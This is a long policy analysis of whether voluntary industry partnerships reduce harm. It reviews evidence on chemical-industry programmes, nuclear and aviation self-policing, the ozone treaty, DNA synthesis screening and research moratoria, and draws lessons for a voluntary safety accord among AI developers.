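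A regression comparing members with non-members does not isolate the effect of Responsible Care, because companies that found it hard to cut pollution may have joined to look greener, and the regression cannot adjust for a difficulty that nobody has measured. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore used several instrumental variables, including the circumstances of a company's other plants. If regulators in New Jersey put pressure on a Dow Chemical plant there, Dow may become more likely to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. Another instrument was whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Such a company had joined for lobbying and other services, and the pollution code was later added to its membership.

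The gap shrank to between 3 and 5 percent with the instruments, and could be due to chance. The plausible range for the effect of membership ran from a 2 percent reduction in pollution to a 12 percent increase. Pollution per employee was falling by about 6 percent a year across all the plants, so even a 2 percent reduction would equal only about four months of that decline.

The estimate is reliable only if the instruments are valid. If Dow learned something in New Jersey and used it in Louisiana, the plants' circumstances would not be separate after all. Another instrument, whether the company was a member the year before, is more doubtful, because whatever made a company struggle last year probably still does. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction with any combination of instruments they tried, but statistical tests cannot prove that an instrument is valid, even though they can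 expose an invalid one.

The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants and reports a worse result than the earlier version, with members polluting 15.9 percent more than equivalent plants. Both versions find that the programme did not reduce pollution, but they differ so much on whether it increased pollution that the finding of harm deserves less confidence.

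### Comparing the years before and after

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, had earlier studied the same programme with data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business.

The data run from 1987 to 1996, which allows a comparison of the years before and after the programme began. After 1990, non-members' yearly reduction in toxic emissions increased by about 11 percentage points, while members' increased by only about 2 points. Subtracting the non-members' change from the members' gives an effect of minus 9 points.

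King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing public attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, non-members are not a clean control group, and comparing members with them makes the programme look worse than it was. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. In a separate analysis that compared each company with itself between 1990 and 1996, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, largely because few companies joined or left in those years. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme brought no improvement than that it did damage.

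One possible explanation is that the codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. King and Lenox write that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any for this.

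### The 33/50 programme and a disagreement about control groups

In 1991, the EPA invited companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Participants set their own targets and could leave at any time. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) reports that only 17 percent of eligible companies joined, but they accounted for 61 percent of the releases. The programme reached its final goal a year early.

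A good deal of the reduction would have happened without the programme, so this is weaker evidence than it appears that a voluntary programme can succeed despite thousands of holdouts. Reductions were measured from a baseline three years before the programme began, and more than a quarter of the total came before the programme could have had much effect. Governments were also phasing out two of the chemicals under the Montreal Protocol because they damaged the ozone layer. Releases of those two fell by 86 percent during the programme, compared with 40 percent for the other 15.

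Economists have disagreed about how much of the remaining reductions to credit to the programme. In *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) found that joining significantly reduced chemical companies' releases between 1991 and 1993, even after correcting for selection. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) found that this effect disappeared in a broader set of industries once they allowed for reductions before the programme and the general trend.

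Bi and Khanna then used data on individual facilities. Of the 12,463 in their sample, 1,033 had committed to the programme, and these cut their releases at a yearly rate 35 percent higher than the others. If the others cut releases by 10 percent a year, for example, participants would have cut theirs by 13.5 percent. The effect extended beyond the two ozone-depleting chemicals. These figures come from a conference draft of a paper later published as *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012).

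Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, also looked at individual facilities and found no effect. They studied 2,034 facilities owned by 197 participating companies, comparing facilities that had made their own commitment with sister facilities that had not.

Both results may be right, because the control groups differ. Vidovic and Khanna compared facilities within companies that had joined, so their comparison would miss any improvement a company made at all its sites. They chose this design to test whether a promise changes behaviour when it brings no reward. The EPA gave certificates and publicity to companies, so a single facility gained almost nothing extra by making its own commitment. The study found no sign that such a promise changes behaviour. Bi and Khanna's comparison includes facilities whose owners never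 joined, so it can reflect the effect of the reward, but it may also reflect other differences between companies.

Bi and Khanna found that facilities that joined in the first year made the largest cuts, while late joiners did not clearly do better than non-participants. The late joiners may have benefited from a reputation that the early joiners had earned for the programme. A partnership could therefore keep adding signatories without changing much behaviour.

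### Audits and self-policing

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, produced a more encouraging result. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and have a way of correcting problems. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on pollution, but it normally involves yearly audits by outsiders, which Responsible Care did not in its early years. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

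In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They first estimated how likely each facility was to join, given its size, emissions, past violations, inspections and local laws. They then used these estimates to adjust the comparison between certified and uncertified facilities.

Potoski and Prakash found that certification reduced the time a facility spent in violation of air pollution rules by 7.7 percentage points. That is about 1.8 months over the two years of the study, during which the average facility was in violation for 2.7 months. The true effect could plausibly be anything from about a week to three and a half months. The estimate also relies partly on the assumption that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join the programme.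 They defend this assumption by arguing that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures, not amounts of pollution. A plant with high emissions may still have more equipment that can go wrong, but they report that the result holds without the assumption.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) examines facilities that committed to another EPA programme, which encouraged companies to police themselves. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports that these facilities on average had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators scrutinised them less. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence for this only among facilities that already had clean records, and none among those with worse histories.

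A promise to self-police may be a useful sign that a well-run company deserves fewer inspections, but it is weak evidence when the company has often broken the law. This is a problem for anyone who wants a partnership to reform careless companies. The evidence on which companies benefit is mixed, however. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that Responsible Care did somewhat better at dirtier plants than at cleaner ones, though a dirty plant does not necessarily break the law.

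### What the more successful programmes had in common

| Programme | Outside checks on members | Penalties for members | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | None required | Expulsion, but never used for poor performance | No reduction in pollution |
| 33/50 | None on promises, though emissions were public | None | Studies disagree |
| ISO 14001 | Yearly audits | Little beyond the risk of failing an audit | Less time in violation of the law |

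Outside audits fit the pattern best. Potoski and Prakash suggest that audits discourage deliberate violations, while the management system helps prevent violations that come from ignorance. But they measured compliance with the law, whereas the Responsible Care studies measured pollution. Better record-keeping and clearer responsibilities may be enough to bring a plant back into compliance without making it much cleaner. So the table doesn't show that outside audits would have led Responsible Care to reduce pollution. The programme made independent certification mandatory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, so the findings from the 1990s describe a weaker version of it.

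Publishing companies' results cannot explain the difference between these programmes. The EPA published emissions data for both members and non-members of Responsible Care, yet members did no better than other companies. Publication may well have led the whole industry to pollute less, but comparing members with non-members cannot show an effect shared by both groups.

The effect of a credible threat of regulation is hard to test for a similar reason. If a government says it will regulate an industry unless pollution falls, companies outside a voluntary programme also have reason to pollute less. A study might then find no difference between members and non-members even though the threat had worked well on both.

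These studies also do not show what expulsion would do, because Responsible Care had the power to expel members but had not used it. King and Lenox point out that competition law often limits the penalties a trade association can impose on its members. It could also limit how AI companies punish one another for breaking a common standard, so they may need a regulator to impose the penalties.

King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) lists features that effective programmes share. They can discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and they evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties. The usual example is the nuclear industry's self-policing body, which had a powerful regulator behind it. The list is sensible, but it comes from comparing a small number of programmes that differ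 in many ways. An industry with a strong regulator may be more willing to accept audits and also more careful for other reasons, which is a selection effect at the level of whole programmes.

The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, adds that most companies may comply voluntarily only if somebody compels the minority of free riders to comply too. This fits the decline in contributions in the public goods games and is an argument for co-regulation.

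### Whether voluntary programmes keep stronger laws away

An ineffective programme may do harm if it persuades legislators that they don't need to act. Some companies have probably intended this. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes Responsible Care as a response to the public's poor opinion of the chemical industry. But King and Lenox write that the association that created it was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation and was still strongly committed to preventing outside intervention. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research by Givel, who used the association's formerly confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort meant to stave off regulation. Innes and Sam (2008) note that voluntary cuts in pollution may discourage campaigners from lobbying for tighter standards.

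This is some evidence of motive but weak evidence of success. To show that a programme prevented a law, researchers would have to know what legislators would have done without it, which they cannot observe. Congress had listed the 33/50 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, before the programme started, and companies expected binding technical standards from 2000. The programme may have brought some reductions forward, but it did not stop Congress from acting. The effect on enforcement is better documented. Toffel and Short found that regulators relaxed their scrutiny of facilities that had promised to police themselves.

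Forestalling a law isn't always bad for the public. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger discuss a theoretical model by Dawson and Segerson in which a critical number of companies cut pollution, even though others free-ride, because all of the companies would face stricter regulation if the programme failed. This group is like Barrett's coalition of four, except that the threat of regulation is part of the reason companies stay in. But when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for groups of plants in Responsible Care that behaved this way, they found significant reductions at only about 1 percent of participating plants.

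A voluntary programme can leave the public worse off if it makes a good law less likely. Suppose a law would cut some harm by 30 percent and has an even chance of passing, so the expected cut is 15 percent. A voluntary programme would cut the harm by 5 percent if the law fails, but it lowers the law's chance of passing to 30 percent. The expected cut falls to 12.5 percent, with 9 percent from the law and 3.5 percent from the programme. If the programme could cut the harm by 10 percent instead, the expected cut would be 16 percent, slightly better than with no programme. A weak programme is therefore most harmful when a good law has a real chance of passing, but even a small improvement is worth having when no law is likely.

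### Why AI is harder to study

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had thousands of plants to compare, and most chemical companies had not joined Responsible Care. They note that in concentrated industries, nearly all companies tend to join a programme at the same time, which makes its effects difficult to identify. The Accord is an extreme case, since all six AI companies signed it on the same day. If each had a 50 percent chance of becoming safer over the next year without the Accord, there would be about an 11 percent chance that at least five of them did. The companies that didn't sign are poor controls, since a cloud provider or a Chinese developer differs from the signatories in many other ways.

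Researchers would also have less time to study an AI partnership. The Responsible Care studies used about a decade of data on factories that made much the same products throughout. Frontier developers replace their models several times in a decade, and each new model brings different risks and tests. A fall in incidents could mean that the partnership worked, that the new models behaved better or that people had stopped using the old ones. By the time researchers could separate these explanations, the partnership would probably be governing a different technology.

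Harm from AI is also harder to measure than a chemical release. A pound of a given chemical is the same at every plant, and researchers can weight it by toxicity. No comparable unit exists for a biased loan decision, a model that helps a hacker or a small change in the chance of a catastrophe. Companies can count failed safety tests, but a company that looks harder for problems will find more of them. An honest member could look worse than a careless holdout, just as careful reporting may have made Responsible Care members look dirty.

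Voluntary reports are not enough to show whether a voluntary programme works. Vidovic and Khanna cite evidence that companies were selective in what they told the US government about cuts in greenhouse gases, so the reported cuts may have been greenwash. Vidovic and Khanna could study the 33/50 programme because the law required factories to report their toxic releases whether or not they had joined. King and Lenox thought a study like their own would be almost impossible in many other industries, which lacked such reporting rules. A government that wants to know whether an AI partnership works could require members and holdouts to report the same kinds of incidents in the same way, starting before the partnership takes effect.

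## Case histories of partnerships that began with holdouts

Even without a control group, researchers can reconstruct who resisted a partnership, what changed their minds, who checked on members and what happened to those who broke the rules. They can do this for partnerships covering nuclear power, airlines, ozone-depleting chemicals and synthetic DNA, although in each case something other than the partnership may explain much of the outcome.

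### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Later that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). INPO inspects plants against standards that go beyond legal requirements. It says in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026) that every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always been a member.

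The resistance therefore came from members, some of whom challenged INPO during its first five years, according to a presentation from CSIS, a Washington think tank. After a review by senior executives, the industry gave INPO more authority and demanded more of its members.

Members had financial reasons to accept this. INPO's inspection results affect their insurance premiums, and Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. American law also makes nuclear companies share the cost of a serious accident at any one plant, so each has a stake in how the others behave, as reflected in the title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*.

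An inspection team usually has about 20 members, including staff from other companies' plants. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it gives every plant a grade and presents the grades at a conference of chief executives, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. An executive with a bad grade has to face other executives whose companies would share the bill for an accident. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that in its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems.

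Persuasion did not always work. In December 1984, INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and described the problems as longstanding, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the local watchdog group TMIA. The next year, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The plant's owner had still not fixed the problems by March 1987, when the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators were sleeping on duty.

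INPO reports that the median plant is available to produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output, and that workers' radiation doses and accident rates across the industry are near record lows. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, but from the lowest rates on record.

These figures can't show how much INPO contributed. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every plant has since had to answer to both bodies. Owners also earn more when their plants run reliably, so they had a reason to improve maintenance anyway. William Reilly, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, called INPO a great success but described it as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute. The Peach Bottom case supports his view, because INPO was good at finding trouble but the industry still needed a regulator that could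 close a plant.

The industry was also unusually easy to organise. Reilly's commission counted only 26 companies running reactors at 66 sites, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. Most of them sold electricity in different regions, so they lost no customers by teaching one another to run safer plants. Organising the industry may become harder as new kinds of companies arrive. In ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, an INPO executive acknowledges having had little contact with some new reactor vendors, many of which design very small reactors.

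### Airlines that report their own mistakes

In 1997, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) joined airlines, manufacturers and unions in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Its members studied accidents to find their causes and agreed on safety measures, which airlines then committed to carry out. An airline gained little by staying out, because it needed the FAA's permission to carry passengers either way.

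CAST's harder problem was a lack of information. As accidents became rarer, the partners had fewer to learn from, so they needed to know about mistakes that had not yet killed anyone. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers knew about these mistakes but could lose their jobs or licences for admitting them.

Reporting programmes offered them protection. Under the main programme for airline employees, the FAA generally does not punish someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate disregard for safety. Airlines also share flight-recorder data, and the FAA has agreed not to use it for punishment except in similarly serious cases.

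By 2016, a shared system for analysing safety data connected about 185 sources from government and industry, according to the American road-safety agency NHTSA (2016). Private flying joined later than the airlines, through a link to a database that the University of North Dakota built in 2013 (Flight Safety Foundation). An airline can legally ignore a CAST measure unless the FAA has made it compulsory, which the FAA can do when persuasion fails.

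CAST set out to cut the death rate in American commercial aviation by 80 percent in ten years. MITRE, the research organisation that analyses the shared data, credits it with an 83 percent cut. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports a 95 percent fall in deaths per 100 million passengers over 20 years.

Flying was already becoming safer, though. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has fallen by about half every ten years for five decades. If the American death rate had only followed that trend, it would have fallen by 50 percent in CAST's first decade and 75 percent over two. It actually fell further, to about a third of the trend level after ten years and a fifth after twenty.

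CAST probably didn't cause all of that difference either. Two crashes in 1996 killed 340 people, so if the starting point includes that year, part of the improvement is a return to normal. During the same period, the FAA also made equipment that warns pilots of approaching terrain compulsory. Still, the reporting programmes gave the partners information they would not otherwise have had. A regulator probably couldn't have forced people to disclose much of it, because a pilot who nearly makes a fatal mistake may be the only person who knows.

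AI companies have less reason to be so open. A company that reports an incident may give evidence to someone who wants to sue it and reveal to competitors how its systems work. A government could promise not to punish companies for honest reports, but it could not easily stop competitors from learning from them.

### The ozone treaty and its trade bans

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Many developing countries, including China and India, stayed out at first. They had caused little of the damage and did not want to pay for more expensive chemicals when their people were just beginning to buy refrigerators.

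The treaty made staying out costly by restricting trade with non-members. UNEP's *Article 4*, which contains the treaty's trade rules, required each member to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and then ban imports of those products from non-members, although a member could object to the list. A non-member that made refrigerators with CFCs could therefore lose its export markets in member countries.

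A non-member could avoid the trade bans if it followed the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it, so the bans depended on what holdouts did and not only on their refusal to sign. A country that joined but rejected the controls on a particular chemical counted as a non-member for that chemical, so it could not accept only the easy controls and still trade freely in the other chemicals.

The trade rules were meant to attract members and also to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty, a clear form of leakage. Brack, who studied the rules in detail, found that the negotiators later disagreed about which purpose had mattered more.

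Poorer countries also received money to help them give up the chemicals. Representatives of sixty countries renegotiated the treaty in London in June 1990, as Gallagher describes, and created a fund, paid for by richer members, to cover the extra cost. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty, according to the OECD, and every member of the United Nations has since done so.

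Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* concludes that the trade provisions contributed significantly to this growth in membership. The timing suggests that money mattered at least as much to the two largest holdouts, which had known about the trade bans since 1987 but joined only after the London meeting. But the threat of losing export markets makes a payment more attractive, so the two measures may have worked mainly in combination.

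Members mostly reported their own figures, which made cheating possible. A member that missed its targets could expect help first, then a warning, and in serious cases the loss of some of its treaty rights. Smugglers built a black market in CFCs after governments restricted the legal supply. Even so, countries have phased out nearly all the chemicals the treaty originally covered.

Cheap substitutes are the main rival explanation. Chemical companies were already developing replacements during the negotiations, and CFC manufacturers could sell those too. In Barrett's example of ten actors, if a substitute had cut the cost of the effort from 3.5 to 0.9, all ten would have made the effort without a treaty, because it would have cost each of them less than its own benefit of 1. The richest countries were probably in a similar position, since they had the most to lose from skin cancer and could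 easily afford the replacements.

The existence of substitutes for CFCs better explains why rich countries were willing to join the treaty than why every country joined. India and China would have gone on making CFCs for longer if nobody had paid them to stop. The treaty also helped create the substitutes, because a chemical company will invest more in a replacement if it knows governments are about to restrict the original.

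Other treaties show that trade rules alone are not enough. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has similar restrictions, and *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), written for negotiators of a plastics treaty, discusses it alongside the Montreal Protocol. The United States signed the Basel Convention in 1990 but has never ratified it. A large country can choose to accept the restrictions rather than join.

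### Companies that screen orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, and somebody could order part of a pathogen. The industry recognised this risk in 2006, when a reporter from *The Guardian* used an invented company name to have a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

The DNA synthesis industry's first attempts at cooperation went badly. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how seven companies formed a consortium that relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive. Five German companies then started a separate group and drafted a code under which a human expert would examine suspicious orders. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, neither of them in the German group, proposed a faster and cheaper method without the expert. Critics called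 it less effective than what many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it within months.

That November, the same two manufacturers and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a protocol very similar to the German code. The holdouts had tried to set a weaker standard and given up under criticism, so reputation had some influence. Fear of the law probably did too. In 2004, Congress had made it a serious crime to produce the smallpox virus without permission, and manufacturers worried that an order might implicate them. They also hoped that acting early would lead to more sensible regulation.

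The five founders had about 80 percent of the world's capacity for making genes, according to IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, later gave the same estimate for the consortium's share of the market, which would leave about one order in five unscreened. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that the public can identify.

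Both figures could be right, because large companies receive most of the orders. But a criminal needs only one careless supplier, so market share is a poor guide to safety here. The 69 may also be too low, since some companies may screen without advertising it. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want disclosure rules to leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't tell which suppliers might let an order through. A partnership can usually shame holdouts by naming them, but here a public list of holdouts would help criminals choose a supplier.

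Checks on members were weak. A supplier had to demonstrate its screening to join the consortium, but nobody required another test afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which an invented organisation with no laboratory placed deceptive orders for dangerous material with 38 suppliers. The orders were filled by 12 of the 13 IGSC members (92 percent) and 24 of the 25 non-members (96 percent). Joining therefore made almost no difference on this test, though the testers were trying to get past the screening, and members may do better against cruder attempts.

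An absence of attacks would not prove that screening works, because other obstacles may be preventing them. Some biologists have long argued that turning DNA into a working pathogen takes practical skill that few people have, and existing laws restrict many of the most dangerous materials.

Screening also puts members at a commercial disadvantage. The price of DNA has fallen much faster than the cost of expert review of an order, and a supplier that skips screening can be cheaper and faster. The larger American companies have therefore asked for a law that would cover their competitors. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues for uniform rules, and in June 2026 a group of scientists, technologists and former officials called for compulsory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

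Governments have moved slowly. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared they were screening, starting in April 2025. President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

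The new policy is much stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify screening systems and send suppliers test orders instead of taking their word that they comply. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

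Economists recommend this kind of exclusive benefit. Certified suppliers can sell to federally funded laboratories and others can't, so the government puts pressure on holdouts through their customers. This pressure may reach well beyond the United States. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) estimates that American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of purchases, and that rules covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. China has no national policy on screening, but two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, already take part in the IGSC.

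The current policy covers only part of that market. Privately funded laboratories can still buy from anyone, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* puts their share of American research on human pathogens at about 25 percent. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that American experts also criticize the policy for leaving out machines already in laboratories and for giving NIST a lot of work without enough money to do it.

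Seventeen years after the IGSC began, its members are still waiting for a law that applies to everyone. Bills in both chambers of Congress would help close the gap. In Europe, a proposed law would require every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA there to screen orders, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

### Which of these conditions hold for AI

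Well-known partnerships are more likely to be successes. People write books about INPO and hold up the Montreal Protocol as a model for other treaties, but few have heard of the DNA consortium that faded because it depended on volunteers. Responsible Care is an exception, famous partly because economists found that it didn't reduce pollution. A condition that appears in several successes may have been just as common among forgotten failures, so the table is only suggestive evidence of what helps.

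| Condition | Nuclear plants | Airlines | Ozone treaty | DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few actors controlled most of the activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes at first, less clearly now |
| Someone else checked on members | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only when they joined |
| The law restrained non-members too | Yes | Yes | No | Only for some pathogens |
| Staying out was costly | Insurance | Not very | Lost trade | Lost customers, from 2027 |
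| Complying was cheap or paid for itself | Mostly | Mostly | Once substitutes existed | No |

Frontier AI developers meet the first condition. Six companies signed the Accord, far fewer than the 26 that ran nuclear plants. But AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, which the nuclear companies mostly did not. The people who run open-weight models and the organisations that use AI do not meet the condition.

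Outside checks have only just started, with Anthropic's embedded evaluators and the audits the Accord calls for. The IGSC's experience is a warning against testing a company once and then trusting it, particularly since developers replace their models so often.

The United States has no general law that makes a frontier developer follow safety rules if it refuses to sign, although the European Union has a law behind its code. Microsoft and Amazon have faced no obvious penalty for staying out of the Accord. The lack of a penalty is probably the easiest condition for a government to change. Without waiting for every company to agree, it could buy AI only from those that pass outside tests, much as the new DNA policy does with laboratory supplies.

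The cost of compliance depends on what the rules require. A developer can pay for safety tests and incident reports out of its ordinary budget, and may gain customers by doing so. Slowing down would cost it more. A manufacturer that gave up CFCs could use another coolant and sell just as many refrigerators, but a developer that holds back a more capable model has nothing equally good to sell in its place.

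## Case histories of voluntary pauses in research and testing

Nuclear operators, airlines and DNA suppliers could keep working while following their partnerships' rules. Participants in a pause have to stop some of their work, which makes staying out more tempting. Scientists and governments have still tried pauses several times, with very different results.

### Biologists who put off their own experiments

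In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. They usually copied it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some worried that an altered strain could escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that nobody had demonstrated the danger and that waiting would delay worthwhile science.

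But they asked for only a limited pause. Berg recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg* that they thought a wide variety of experiments could go ahead without any risk. To find a way to end the pause, they proposed an international meeting early the next year to discuss how to handle the hazards.

About 150 scientists from 13 countries, most of them American, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that on the last morning they voted overwhelmingly to end the seven-month pause and resume work with safeguards. Only four or five voted against the full statement of those safeguards, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

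The scientists had used the pause to work out rules that matched precautions to estimated risk. They also developed the idea of using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. For the time being, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* still ruled out the most dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA that contained toxin genes. A committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the rules for federally funded laboratories the day after the conference ended.

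According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. That is easier to establish for scientists who publish their work than for those who don't. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) reports that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in a secret biological weapons programme. Outsiders would probably not have known if these members had done any of the deferred experiments during the pause, though their involvement in the programme doesn't show that they did.

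The episode shows that ambitious, competitive scientists will pause their work for a few months without a law requiring it. The dangers turned out to be minimal, so we can't tell whether a pause would have prevented a disaster. Little money was at stake yet, either, though some people had noticed the commercial possibilities. A few weeks before the conference, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

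### Two pauses on making flu viruses more dangerous

News emerged in late 2011 that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that the researchers modelled the pause partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium.

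The pause on H5N1 transmission research lasted a year. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting recommended continuing it until the authorities had settled the safety conditions for the research. Japan and the United States still hadn't settled theirs when researchers went back to work in January 2013. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) had argued that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to decide. They had a point, because waiting would have let the slowest government stop the research everywhere.

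During the pause, some governments reviewed their safety rules, and the World Health Organization issued guidance on laboratory precautions. But nobody independently assessed whether the benefits of the research outweighed the risks, as CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) notes. The people who declared that the pause had achieved its aims wanted to resume their work. The microbiologist Richard Ebright called the decision to resume "premature and irresponsible".

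In May 2013, a team at China's Harbin Veterinary Research Institute reported that it had made 127 hybrids of H5N1 and a pandemic human flu virus, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs. The team said it had finished these experiments before the pause and, because of the pause, had not tested the hybrids in ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Lab-made H5N1-H1N1 viruses spread in guinea pigs* (2013). If so, the pause restrained a laboratory far from its organisers, though outsiders largely had to take the team's word for the dates.

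The next pause began in October 2014, when the US government stopped releasing money for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible between mammals. This paused 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish their review in 2015. But the pause lasted until December 2017, when the government adopted a framework for deciding which of these experiments to fund.

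Researchers couldn't end this pause by writing to a journal, but they could avoid it if they had other funding. When the earlier pause ended, Fouchier had similarly planned to restart the experiments that NIH did not fund, while Kawaoka had to wait for the American rules.

### Edited babies despite an international consensus

In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human genome editing. The organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that doing so was appropriate. They set no date for reviewing this position and appointed nobody to decide when the conditions had been met.

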